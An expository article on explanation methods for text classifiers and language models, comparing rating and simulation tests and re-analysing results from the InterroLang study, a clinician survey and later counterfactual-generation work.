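# Which explanations of text-model predictions people find helpful, and whether those explanations help them predict the model

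## Types of explanation for text models, and two ways to test them

A text model is a program that takes in written language and returns an output, such as the label "positive" for a film review or the answer to a question. Most text models today are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review got its label. Explanation methods try to help by attaching something readable to a single prediction, such as a sentence that gives a reason or a few highlighted words. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the demand for explanations arises because engineers can rarely write down everything they want from a system. A loan classifier may meet its accuracy target and still discriminate in a way that no one thought to measure, and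 an explanation could help someone notice the discrimination.

Readers may also find an explanation clear and convincing but come away with a wrong idea of the model, and this failure is hard to spot. Researchers therefore test explanations on people, either by asking what they think of an explanation or by checking whether they can predict the model's output after reading it.

### One review, seven explanations

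*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses one snippet of a film review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", to illustrate several explanation methods. An imagined classifier labels the snippet positive with a probability of 0.91. The adversarial, counterfactual and training examples in the table come from the paper, but their probabilities and all the other entries are made up.

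| Type of explanation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | "The reviewer ranks the film above every other comedy of the year, which is strong praise." |
| Feature attribution, by word | "best" 0.5, "unpredictable" 0.2, all other words near 0 |
| Feature attribution, by sentence (if the review had a second sentence about the running time) | first sentence 0.8, second sentence 0.0 |
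| Augmentation | "the year's best and most surprising comedy": still positive |
| Adversarial example | "the year's finest and most unforeseeable comedy": probability of positive drops to 0.08 |
| Counterfactual explanation | "the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy": probability of positive drops to 0.11 |
| Similar training example | "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", labelled positive |

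Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are both small edits that overturn the model's prediction. Madsen and colleagues distinguish them by whether the edit also changes the true label. Replacing "best" with "finest" keeps a review favourable, so the classifier is wrong to change its prediction, and the edit is an adversarial example. Replacing "best" with "worst" makes the review unfavourable, so the classifier is right to change its prediction, and the edit is a counterfactual. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes them slightly differently, saying that adversarial examples change less important parts of the input and counterfactuals change significant parts. On either account, an adversarial example reveals a weakness in the model, while a counterfactual explanation shows what the model treats as the opposite case.

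How much of the explained model goes into an explanation varies a great deal, and the reader usually cannot tell from the explanation itself. Feature attributions are calculations on the model. Integrated Gradients, a common method, starts from a blank input and moves in small steps towards the real one. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. The score of part *i* is then

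score*ᵢ* = (input*ᵢ* − blank*ᵢ*) × average response to part *i* along the way,

and the scores are meant to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the blank one. Another method, LIME, feeds the model many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs; the weights of that linear model serve as the scores. Adding up the word scores inside a sentence gives a sentence-level attribution. The result need not be a coloured heat map, either. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, drop the top-scoring words or sentences into a fixed template, along the lines of "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". That reads like a rationale, but the content still comes from the scores.

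The other types can be linked much more loosely to the model. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a dialogue system in which people question a classifier about its predictions, using tools that vary in how much they involve the classifier. The adversarial examples come from an attack program that targets the classifier itself. The counterfactuals come from Polyjuice, a separate language model that writes edited sentences. Madsen and colleagues observe that the classifier serves only as a filter here, when someone keeps the edits that shift its prediction most. For augmentations, a software library replaces about 30 percent of the words with words that have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The system finds similar training examples by comparing sentence embeddings, without using the classifier. Madsen and colleagues define this last type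 more strictly, as examples that influenced the prediction. Finding them requires estimating how the model's error on this review would change if a given example had been missing from training. Such estimates take a lot of computation, and Feldhus and colleagues use textual similarity as a substitute. It shows the reader what the training data contain, but not what the classifier learned from them.

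Rationales need the most care because they don't come from the model they explain. The classifiers in InterroLang output only labels, so a different language model (GPT-Neo or Dolly) receives the text and the predicted label and writes a reason for the label. This second model has no access to the classifier's workings, so its rationale is a guess about why a classifier might have chosen that label, though a plausible guess reads just like a description of how the classifier actually decided.

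Large language models can write rationales for their own outputs either before or after they answer. Sun (2026) describes both orders in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. For a post-hoc explanation, the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from the input and the answer. For a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes its reasoning first, then produces the answer from the input and the reasoning. Sun warns that even when the reasoning comes first and is coherent, it may justify an answer that other factors determined.

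### Asking readers for a verdict, or for a prediction

In a rating test, people judge explanations. Feldhus and colleagues had raters mark single explanations as positive or negative on correctness, helpfulness and satisfaction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a seven-point scale and the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told raters to give high marks for showing the reasons behind a prediction even when the prediction was wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a variant without a scale, in which people pick the better of two explanations. All of these tests are quick to run, but the raters do not know how the model works, so they can check whether an explanation is "correct" only against the text and common sense.

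In a simulation test, the reader predicts what the model will output, and the experimenter compares the prediction with the model's actual output. Simulatability is how well an observer can make these predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and works out how to change the input to produce a different output. They allowed for "related variants", and one of these became popular. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenters change the input and the participants predict the model's output on the changed input, because predictions are easier to collect than creative edits. From here on, "counterfactual simulation" refers to this version.

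One of their items began with the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had labelled positive. Participants then had to predict the label for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which the model also labelled positive. The edited sentence is a counterfactual test input, which is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation changes the prediction by definition, and the reader sees the new prediction. A counterfactual test input may or may not change the prediction, and the reader has to predict whether it does. The same sentence can serve as either. For example, "the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy" is an explanation when it is shown with the label "negative" and a test input when the label is hidden.

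Participants asked to predict a model's answer can easily give their own instead. To guard against this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer regardless of their own beliefs. Their test questions include pairs such as "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?", which participants would obviously be tempted to answer from their own knowledge.

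Many recent experiments replace the human reader with a predictor model, a language model that makes the predictions instead. This allows thousands of trials at little cost. Madsen and colleagues consider it a bad habit that leads to over-optimistic results, because writing something informative for a person is harder than writing something a program can exploit. At the least, a gain for a predictor model needs to be checked with people before anyone treats it as a gain for people.

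### What a fair simulation test needs

Suppose readers make 100 predictions about a model without explanations and get 62 right. With explanations they get 68 right. The simulatability gain is the difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without = 68% − 62% = 6 percentage points.

A negative gain means that the explanations misled readers. Without the baseline, an experimenter might credit the explanations with all 68 points, although readers could have reached 62 from the inputs alone. The baseline also limits how large the gain can be, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In this example, the gain is 6 out of a possible 38 points, or about 16 percent. A rise from 90 to 96 is also 6 points, but it is 60 percent of the possible improvement. If all 200 predictions are independent, the standard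 error of the difference is close to 7 points, so a gain of 6 in a test this small could easily be luck.

Even a real gain may be hollow. Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the output that the reader is supposed to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with "exhaustion" among the choices. The explanation is that if you run too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. Anyone can match that to an answer without reading the question. Hase and colleagues do not count leakage as a fault in itself, since people's own explanations mostly leak too. Their concern is that it swamps the measurement, so they separate the explanations that leak from those that do not. An explanation counts as leaking if an observer can name the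 output from the explanation alone. They compute the gain within each group and take the plain average of the two:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations).

In the example with 100 predictions, suppose 80 of the explanations leak the answer. Readers copy it, and their correct predictions in that group rise from 50 to 58, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other 20, where readers have to work out the answer, correct predictions fall from 12 to 10, a loss of 10 percentage points. The totals are still 62 and 68, but the adjusted score is zero because the gain and the loss cancel out.

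The other remedy is to explain one input and test readers on a different one, so that they have no answer to copy. Hase and Bansal did this in both of their tests. But the test input can also be too different from the explained one. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the hummingbird answer could be expected to include.

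People can also score well while ignoring the model. If a classifier is right about 90 reviews in 100, a person who judges the reviews well will predict about 90 of its labels. An explanation that helps this person judge the reviews will raise the score while revealing nothing about the classifier. Hase and Bansal balanced the items so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which means anyone who goes by the true label scores 50 percent. Half of the edited inputs kept the original prediction, so repeating the earlier answer would also score 50 percent. Participants had to answer every item. If they could have skipped some, an explanation that applies to very few inputs would have looked better than it was.

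### Plausible, faithful, simulatable

Research on explanations often describes their quality in terms of plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability, which writers sometimes conflate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Simulatability concerns how well people can predict the model's output when they have the explanation. Tests that ask people to rate explanations mostly measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

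A plausible explanation can easily mislead. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are right, so a reader would confidently predict that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca. But when asked, GPT-4 said it is not. Chen and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a printout of a model's raw weights, which is perfectly faithful but almost useless to a person trying to predict anything.

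It is less settled whether a good score on a simulation test is evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues build their measure of faithfulness on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give some reason for caution with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output, yet users who see them make better decisions. They would also produce good scores on a forward simulation test with two labels, even a balanced one, because a reader who can judge the reviews and has noticed the pattern would predict the true label when words are highlighted and the other label when punctuation is. But the highlights would not help the reader predict the model's output on an edited review. This is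 a good reason to give more weight to tests in which the reader has to use an explanation of one input to predict the model's output on another.

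## How raters scored each explanation type in the InterroLang study

InterroLang, a dialogue system that Feldhus and colleagues built in 2023, can give a user a rationale, a list of influential words, a paraphrase or an edited input for the same prediction. Ten people tried it and rated each reply, so their ratings allow a rough comparison between explanation types. The system explains small models far weaker than today's chatbots, and the tools available in 2023 limited the quality of its explanations.

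### A chat about three small classifiers

InterroLang adapts TalkToModel, a chat system for questions about models of tabular data, to text models. A user types a question such as "Which tokens are most important?" (a token is a word or a piece of one). One component translates the question into a short command, another runs the command, and a template turns the result into a reply. The exception is rationales, which a language model writes in full. Users can also ask about things other than the reasons for a prediction, such as what the training data contain, how often the model makes mistakes, or what probability it gives each label.

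The three explained models are relatives of BERT, a type of language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. The first answers yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages from the BoolQ dataset and gets 72 percent right. The second labels tweets from the OLID dataset as offensive or not and gets 81 percent right. The third labels utterances in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset by whether they inform, ask, direct, or commit the speaker to something. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases of a label or assigns the label wrongly, is about 69 percent. Feldhus and colleagues chose a small model for the yes/no questions partly because it makes more mistakes, which gives users more reason to want explanations.

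The ten raters were students of computational linguistics and computer science who already worked at the institute as research assistants. None had used the explained models before. They explored all three models, asked whatever questions they wanted, and gave each reply a positive or negative mark for correctness, helpfulness and satisfaction. They could rate only the latest reply, so they had to rate it before asking a follow-up question. The table shows the percentage of positive marks, with every rater weighted equally regardless of how many replies they marked. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

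| Explanation type | Correct | Helpful | Satisfying | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 62.07 | 62.50 | 65.45 | 63.3 |
| Augmentation | 62.50 | 52.17 | 60.00 | 58.2 |
| Similar training examples | 53.57 | 45.61 | 62.50 | 53.9 |
| Feature attribution, one input | 55.88 | 42.25 | 50.00 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial example | 61.90 | 40.00 | 37.50 | 46.5 |
| Feature attribution, whole dataset | 50.00 | 50.00 | 31.32 | 43.8 |
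| Counterfactual explanation | 40.00 | 27.03 | 21.62 | 29.6 |

Rationales have the highest scores for helpfulness and satisfaction, and are less than half a point below the top score for correctness. Counterfactuals score lowest in every column. Adversarial examples rank third for correctness, behind rationales and augmentations, but fifth of the seven types on average and sixth for helpfulness. Feldhus and colleagues give the third-place ranking in the text of their paper.

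Raters found some replies that didn't explain a prediction more helpful than every type of explanation. They rated 87 percent of the data descriptions and 69 percent of the summaries of the model's mistakes as helpful. They also found label probabilities, performance figures and true labels helpful more often than rationales, but by smaller margins. When the system only displayed an example from the dataset, 44 percent of ratings were positive, slightly more than for attributions for single inputs and much more than for counterfactuals.

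This comparison is a little unfair to explanations, because users can see that an answer about what is in the dataset is complete, while an answer about why the model said "yes" is partial and of uncertain quality. Still, the ratings suggest that several of these explanations were less useful to users than a plain fact about the model would have been.

### Where the low and high marks came from

In a sample conversation from the paper, the BoolQ question is "is there an interstate that goes coast to coast", and the passage describes U.S. Route 20, a highway that runs from the Pacific Northwest to New England, roughly parallel to Interstate 90.

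When the user asks for the most important tokens, InterroLang lists "disco", "##nu", "that", "##nti" and a hyphen. BERT-type models split rare words into pieces, and the double hash marks a piece that continues a word. Three of the five tokens are fragments of "discontinuity", which the passage uses for a gap in the road's official designation. A patient user could put the word back together and wonder whether the model had taken the gap as evidence about the question. Most people would probably see noise. Some of the blame lies with the display, since a system could add up the scores of the fragments and show the whole word. (People also misread highlights made of whole words, which is a separate problem.)

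The attributions for the whole dataset are no easier to use. In the same conversation, the list of the ten most influential tokens across all the data includes "hypothetical", "metaphor", "shepard" and "scout", but not the sentences they came from. A user might reasonably guess that "hypothetical" pushes the model towards "no", but the effect of "scout" is hard to guess. This may be why half of the marks for such lists were positive on helpfulness, but fewer than a third were positive on satisfaction.

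The counterfactual in this conversation is worse. It changes more than a dozen words. For example, Idaho becomes Texas, "US 20" becomes "US 2000", and the "east–west" highway becomes an "end–west" one. The question still asks whether an interstate connects the coasts, and the passage still describes a coast-to-coast road, so the edit doesn't read like an opposite case. According to the reply, the prediction changed from False to True, but the adversarial example in the same conversation starts from a prediction of True for the same question. A user who saw both would not know what the model had originally predicted or which words had mattered.

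That edit at least came with a changed label, but Feldhus and colleagues report that Polyjuice, the program that generated the counterfactuals, often couldn't find any edit that changed the prediction. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained further on existing collections of sentences paired with edited versions. It learned operations such as negating a sentence or reversing its sentiment from these pairs. *TIGTEC* (2023), which proposes a different generator, points out that many classification tasks have no such pairs to learn from. The edits in Polyjuice's training were similar to reversing the sentiment of a film review, but not to turning a request into a promise, as the dialogue model would need.

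Polyjuice also did poorly in *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), which compared several programs that rewrite texts and used a separate classifier to check whether each rewritten text now had the opposite label. Polyjuice succeeded for 37 percent of film reviews and 42 percent of items in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Edits written by people reached the intended label about 93 percent of the time. The low ratings for counterfactuals in InterroLang probably have more to do with Polyjuice than with counterfactuals in general, because raters are unlikely to like an explanation that is meant to show how to change a prediction but leaves it the same.

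Rationales, by contrast, were produced in a way that made them likely to please raters. Feldhus and colleagues collected plausible rationales from ChatGPT and gave them as examples to Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model. Dolly was given the predicted label but not the classifier's workings, so it could produce whatever argument for the label best fit the text. In an example for the hate speech task, the rationale attributes the label to insults about a person's body. A rater would naturally mark this correct, because it is a sensible reason to call a tweet hateful. But the classifier might have based the label on a single swear word, or on a politician's name that often appeared in offensive training tweets.

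The 62 percent for correctness therefore measures the rationales' plausibility, not their faithfulness. It also depends on how well Dolly writes. More than a third of the marks for rationales were negative, and a stronger language model would probably have earned better marks by writing clearer arguments, without giving users any more information about the classifier.

Augmentations may have scored well for a simpler reason. InterroLang prints the replacement words in bold, so users can quickly check the modest claim that the text still means roughly the same thing, which helps the correctness score. But users learn little about the model beyond its tolerance for some synonyms, and augmentations scored 10 points lower on helpfulness than on correctness.

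### Why an adversarial example can be correct but unhelpful

Adversarial examples have the largest gap between correctness and helpfulness in the table, at 22 points. The sample conversation shows how this can happen. The attack program replaces "goes" with "die", giving "is there an interstate that die coast to coast", and the model's prediction changes from True (99.0 percent probability) to False (99.7 percent). The reply is easy to accept as correct because it shows both predictions and highlights the changed word.

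But the user asked about a sensible question and learned how the model handles a garbled one. The example does not show which part of the passage led the model to answer True. It also does not help much with predicting the model's answers to other questions, since few people would write "die" there. It does show that the model can be very confident both before and after a meaningless change, which would be useful to an engineer trying to make the model more robust. The raters had no such task, and they probably took "helpful" to mean helpful for understanding the prediction.

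The strange wording is typical of these attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and service reviews, some untouched and some altered by one of nine attack programs, including PWWS, which InterroLang uses. Participants recognised 60 percent of the altered reviews as the work of a computer and identified about half of the replaced words.

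They also often disagreed with the label the altered review was supposed to keep. People gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 89 percent of the untouched reviews but only 72 percent of the altered ones. For reviews altered with PWWS, the figure was 75 percent. If readers think the sentiment has changed, or can no longer tell, it is unclear whether the model made a mistake. Some of the InterroLang raters who marked adversarial examples as incorrect may have seen edits of this kind.

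### How firm the ranking is

After trying each dataset, the raters also scored the whole dialogue from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with an extra question about fluency.

| Task | Correct | Helpful | Satisfying | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Dialogue acts (DailyDialog) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

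Feldhus and colleagues describe the overall impression as positive, but that overstates scores this close to the midpoint of 3. Helpfulness is above the midpoint for all three tasks, but satisfaction is well below it for the yes/no questions. They suspect that users got too much information at once, or that the replies were not comprehensive enough. The scores don't show whether either reason is right, because each score covers a whole conversation that included data descriptions, rationales and failed counterfactuals.

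Ratings of single replies differ between explanation types, but the paper reports no error bars and no number of ratings per type. The two lowest percentages, 27.03 and 21.62, match 10 and 8 positive ratings out of 37, so the counterfactual scores may rest on only a few dozen ratings. If each type had about 40, the standard error would be close to 8 percentage points for a single score and 11 for the difference between two. Chance could then easily explain the 10-point lead of rationales over augmentations on helpfulness, but not their 35-point lead over counterfactuals, unless a few raters with strong opinions account for most of it. This is hard to rule out with only ten raters, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

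The study's methods add further uncertainty. Raters chose their own questions, so some explanation types may have had easier inputs than others. InterroLang also misunderstood some questions. The best translation component that Feldhus and colleagues tested turned between 79 and 84 percent of participants' questions into the right command, depending on the dataset. A negative mark for an answer to the wrong question doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. The raters also worked at the institute behind the tool and knew the field, so a typical user might well have been less patient with output like "##nti".

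None of this makes the top and bottom of the table implausible. It does mean that the order in between is weak evidence, and that even the first place of rationales needs support from other raters. (Whether the explanations helped people guess the model's label is a different question, for which Feldhus and colleagues ran a second study.)

### Clinicians also preferred rationales, but only just

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 clinicians in the United States to compare four kinds of explanation. About 78 percent were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were doctors. The model being explained, again a relative of BERT, reads the notes written when a patient enters intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital.

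Two explanations highlighted words in the notes, one using LIME and the other using attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how strongly it combines information from different words. A third retrieved three similar patients from the training data who had the outcome the model predicted. For the fourth, GPT-4 received the notes and the prediction and wrote the three best reasons for the predicted outcome and the three best against it. The survey did not include counterfactuals.

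Participants saw one example of each explanation type, in random order, with a description of how the method works. They rated how understandable, reasonable and useful each one was, then ranked all four. Fifteen participants ranked rationales first, 12 ranked LIME first, and nobody ranked attention highlights first. No participant gave rationales a negative rating on how understandable or reasonable they were. Eighteen agreed that rationales increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME.

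Hou and Wang call this a strong preference for rationales, but fewer than half of the participants (15 of 32) chose them, and LIME would have led if two of those 15 had chosen it instead. The survey gives better evidence that people dislike poor highlights. Twenty-one participants complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several were annoyed that words like "of" and "with" were marked as important. LIME highlighted words such as "intubated" and "unresponsive", and 14 participants said its highlights matched how they think. So a single score for "feature attribution", as in the InterroLang table, hides large differences between methods.

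LIME's ratings may also have been higher because Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to make sure that they contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant. Without such a check, LIME explanations can be much noisier. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) looked at the highest-scoring words in LIME explanations for 20 hospital discharge summaries and found that uninformative words were common. The check would also have removed any GPT-4 rationale with an obvious medical mistake. The ratings therefore show what clinicians think of good examples, but a hospital that used these methods every day would also get bad ones.

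Like InterroLang, the survey measured whether explanations seemed plausible, not whether they reflected how the model made its predictions. Fifteen participants described the rationales as accurate, but Hou and Wang counted a comment under "accurate" when the explanation fitted what clinicians expect and how they reason. The prediction model was also not very good. It was right about 88 percent of the time, while always predicting survival would have been right for almost 90 percent of the test patients. The model did identify some of the deaths, which always predicting survival would have missed. A fluent medical argument could easily make such a model look more competent than it is.

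Preferences also depended on the situation and the criterion. One participant said that highlights save time, which matters in intensive care, and that rationales offer more depth when there is time to read them. Retrieved patients increased trust more than either kind of highlight, because clinicians are used to reasoning from past cases, yet participants liked this method least for real clinical work.

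### Better counterfactuals get better ratings

If Polyjuice was the main problem with counterfactuals, a more reliable generator should raise their ratings. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), two of whom had worked on InterroLang, provide the most direct evidence in *iFlip*. In their method, a large language model edits the input, and the explained model then predicts a label for the result. If the label is not the intended one, the language model gets feedback and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. In the version that people rated, the feedback is the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

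Three raters scored counterfactuals for ten news articles on six-point scales. The two comparison methods, FIZLE and CGG, are simpler and prompt a language model for an edit only once. FIZLE's prompt requests a small edit that changes the label, and CGG's prompt also identifies the important words. The flip rate in the table is the share of edits that changed the explained model's prediction. It comes from a larger automatic test on the same news dataset, across three language models.

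| Method | Complete | Satisfying | Feasible | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 36–53% |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 | 16–42% |
| iFlip with written feedback | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 | 73–90% |

The rise in satisfaction from below 3 to above 5 is large, and the raters agreed with each other fairly well. The question would lead one to expect roughly this result, because it asked whether the counterfactual "effectively shows how to reach a different outcome". An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged cannot do that, however well it reads. Wang and colleagues examined the failures of the simpler methods and found that some edits replaced only some mentions of a name or organisation, so the article stayed on its old topic, while others did not fit the context.

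However, iFlip usually has to rewrite more of a news article than FIZLE does to move it from one topic to another, so users have more changes to look through to find the ones that mattered. iFlip also fails quite often on harder tasks. On SNLI, with written feedback, it changed the prediction in roughly 57 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the language model and on which of the two sentences it edited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three raters and ten articles are a very small sample, and they leave testing whether these counterfactuals help people predict the model to future work.

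An edit that changes the model's prediction may not make sense to a reader either. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 native English speakers labelled texts that five language models had written as counterfactuals, using two prompting methods. The study did not ask them whether the texts were helpful. Depending on the model and method, people saw a changed topic in 62 to 87 percent of news articles, but a changed sentiment in only 42 to 73 percent of film reviews. On SNLI, they always saw a changed label, whatever the model and method. Automatic checks were a poor substitute for these judgements, since even the best judge models differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average.

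The film review figures matter because a classifier may switch from positive to negative on an edited review that people still read as positive. Under Madsen and colleagues' distinction, such an edit is an adversarial example, even if the system presents it as a counterfactual. A user who takes it for an opposite case will be confused about the model or the review. In a small rating study in *CREST*, with two raters for each of two datasets, edits by people scored higher on validity and naturalness than those from both programs tested, although language models have improved a great deal since then.

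Larger rating studies of counterfactuals mostly use tables of facts about a person instead of texts. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings from 206 people, who scored 30 counterfactuals on scales that included feasibility, trust and completeness. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues gave 41 participants realistic credit applications over two days. A measure that accounted for how hard each change would be for the participant correctly predicted which counterfactual they would prefer 84 percent of the time. The same change can be easy for one applicant and hard for another, so the smallest change isn't always the one people want. This may also be true of text, where researchers tend to reward the smallest edit, but nobody has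 to carry out an edit to a film review the way an applicant has to raise their income.

Researchers still evaluate counterfactuals for text mostly with automatic measures. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses measures such as faithfulness and how small the edit is, with the caveat that these may not capture whether people understand the explanations or find them useful. The few people who rated counterfactuals from recent language models did not see rationales next to them. A counterfactual that reliably changes the prediction could quite possibly rank near the top of the InterroLang table now, but no one in these studies made that comparison.

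## Whether the same explanations helped people guess the model's label

Raters in InterroLang's first study could call an explanation helpful without having to use it. Feldhus and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which participants read explanations, guessed the model's label, and marked each explanation as helpful or unhelpful. The helpfulness ratings and the accuracy of the guesses roughly agree, but participants made so few wrong guesses that accuracy barely differs between explanation types.

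### Six people with nine inputs each

Four of the six participants had co-written the paper, and the other two were students from the first study. Each got nine random inputs, three from each dataset (yes/no questions, tweets and everyday conversations), for a total of 54 guesses if everyone finished. No two participants had the same input, because they all entered their guesses in one spreadsheet and could have seen each other's answers.

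For every input, the participant shuffled a list of six explanation types and asked InterroLang for the first one. If the system misinterpreted the question, they ignored the reply and asked again. After reading the explanation, they could guess the model's label or move on to the next type on the list, up to all six. A guess counted as correct if it matched the model's label, even when the model was wrong. After guessing, participants rated each explanation type 1 (helpful), −1 (not helpful) or 0 (unused).

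The list did not include augmentations, which had come second to rationales in the ratings. It did include attributions for whole sentences as well as for words. For each type, Feldhus and colleagues ignored the zeros and calculated three percentages:

helpfulness ratio = explanations marked helpful ÷ all marked explanations

accuracy = marked explanations followed by a correct guess ÷ all marked explanations

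accuracy when helpful = explanations marked helpful and followed by a correct guess ÷ explanations marked helpful

The last column of the table is the average number of turns that participants needed before guessing.

| Explanation type | Helpfulness ratio | Accuracy | Accuracy when helpful | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 68.42 | 94.74 | 100.00 | 3.70 |
| Feature attribution, by word | 82.86 | 91.43 | 93.10 | 3.85 |
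| Feature attribution, by sentence | 60.00 | 90.00 | 94.44 | 3.84 |
| Similar training examples | 61.54 | 88.46 | 87.50 | 4.00 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 25.00 | 85.00 | 80.00 | 4.14 |
| Adversarial example | 56.00 | 84.00 | 85.71 | 4.00 |

A correct guess counts toward every type of explanation the participant opened, so these accuracies don't measure the effect of each type separately. For example, if a participant opens an adversarial example, then some similar tweets, then a rationale, and correctly guesses "offensive", all three types get credit, even if the guess depended only on the rationale. A useless explanation can therefore score well if people usually see it alongside a useful one. This is probably why counterfactuals reach 85 percent even though participants found only a quarter of them helpful.

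### How many wrong guesses there were

The paper gives percentages without counts, but the counts can be worked out fairly well. For example, no type can have more than 54 marks, and within that limit only 32 out of 35 gives 91.43 percent. The counts in the next table are reconstructed this way, not published data. They are the smallest that fit all three percentages, except for rationales, where the table uses 36 correct out of 38 although 18 out of 19 would also fit. The larger count brings the total to 174 marks instead of 155, which is closer to the 188 dialogue turns that Feldhus and colleagues recorded. Repeated questions and explanations that nobody marked could account for the remaining 14 turns.

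| Explanation type | Correct guesses | Marked helpful | Correct when helpful | Correct when not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 36 of 38 | 26 of 38 | 26 of 26 | 10 of 12 |
| Feature attribution, by word | 32 of 35 | 29 of 35 | 27 of 29 | 5 of 6 |
| Feature attribution, by sentence | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 12 |
| Similar training examples | 23 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 14 of 16 | 9 of 10 |
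| Counterfactual explanation | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 13 of 15 |
| Adversarial example | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 11 |
| All types | 156 of 174 | 108 of 174 | 100 of 108 | 56 of 66 |

Each accuracy figure depends on only two to four errors. One more correct guess would have raised counterfactuals from 85 to 90 percent, level with sentence attributions. Even the widest gap, between rationales and adversarial examples, gives a p-value of about 0.20 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If the two types were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The p-value is only a rough guide, because the test assumes each guess counts towards only one type, and many of these count towards both.

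The 18 errors in the table also come from fewer than 18 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess counts against every explanation the participant had marked for that input. There were at least four wrong guesses, since adversarial examples have four errors and can appear only once per input. Participants marked more than three explanations per guess on average, so five or six wrong guesses is a reasonable estimate. The accuracy ranking may therefore depend on which explanations a few people had marked when they made those guesses.

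The helpfulness marks differ far more. Participants found 29 of 35 word attributions helpful but only 5 of 20 counterfactuals, a gap of 58 percentage points. If the marks were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. They are not quite independent, because each person gave many of them, but the gap is so large that it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

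How often participants opened each type of explanation may also indicate which types led them to guess. The order was random, so they should have opened all six types about equally often unless some tended to make them stop looking. Rationales and word attributions have the most marks and counterfactuals the fewest, which would make sense if a rationale often prompted a guess and left the later types unopened. But Polyjuice, the program that generated the counterfactuals, often failed to find an edit that changed the prediction, and participants may have marked some of those failures as unused.

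### Did helpful explanations go with correct guesses?

Across the six types, the rank correlation between the helpfulness ratio and accuracy is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. The orders differ only by swaps between neighbours, such as rationales coming first on accuracy and word attributions first on helpfulness. But with only six types, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 6 percent of the time even if the two orders were unrelated. The accuracy order is also fragile, for the reasons above.

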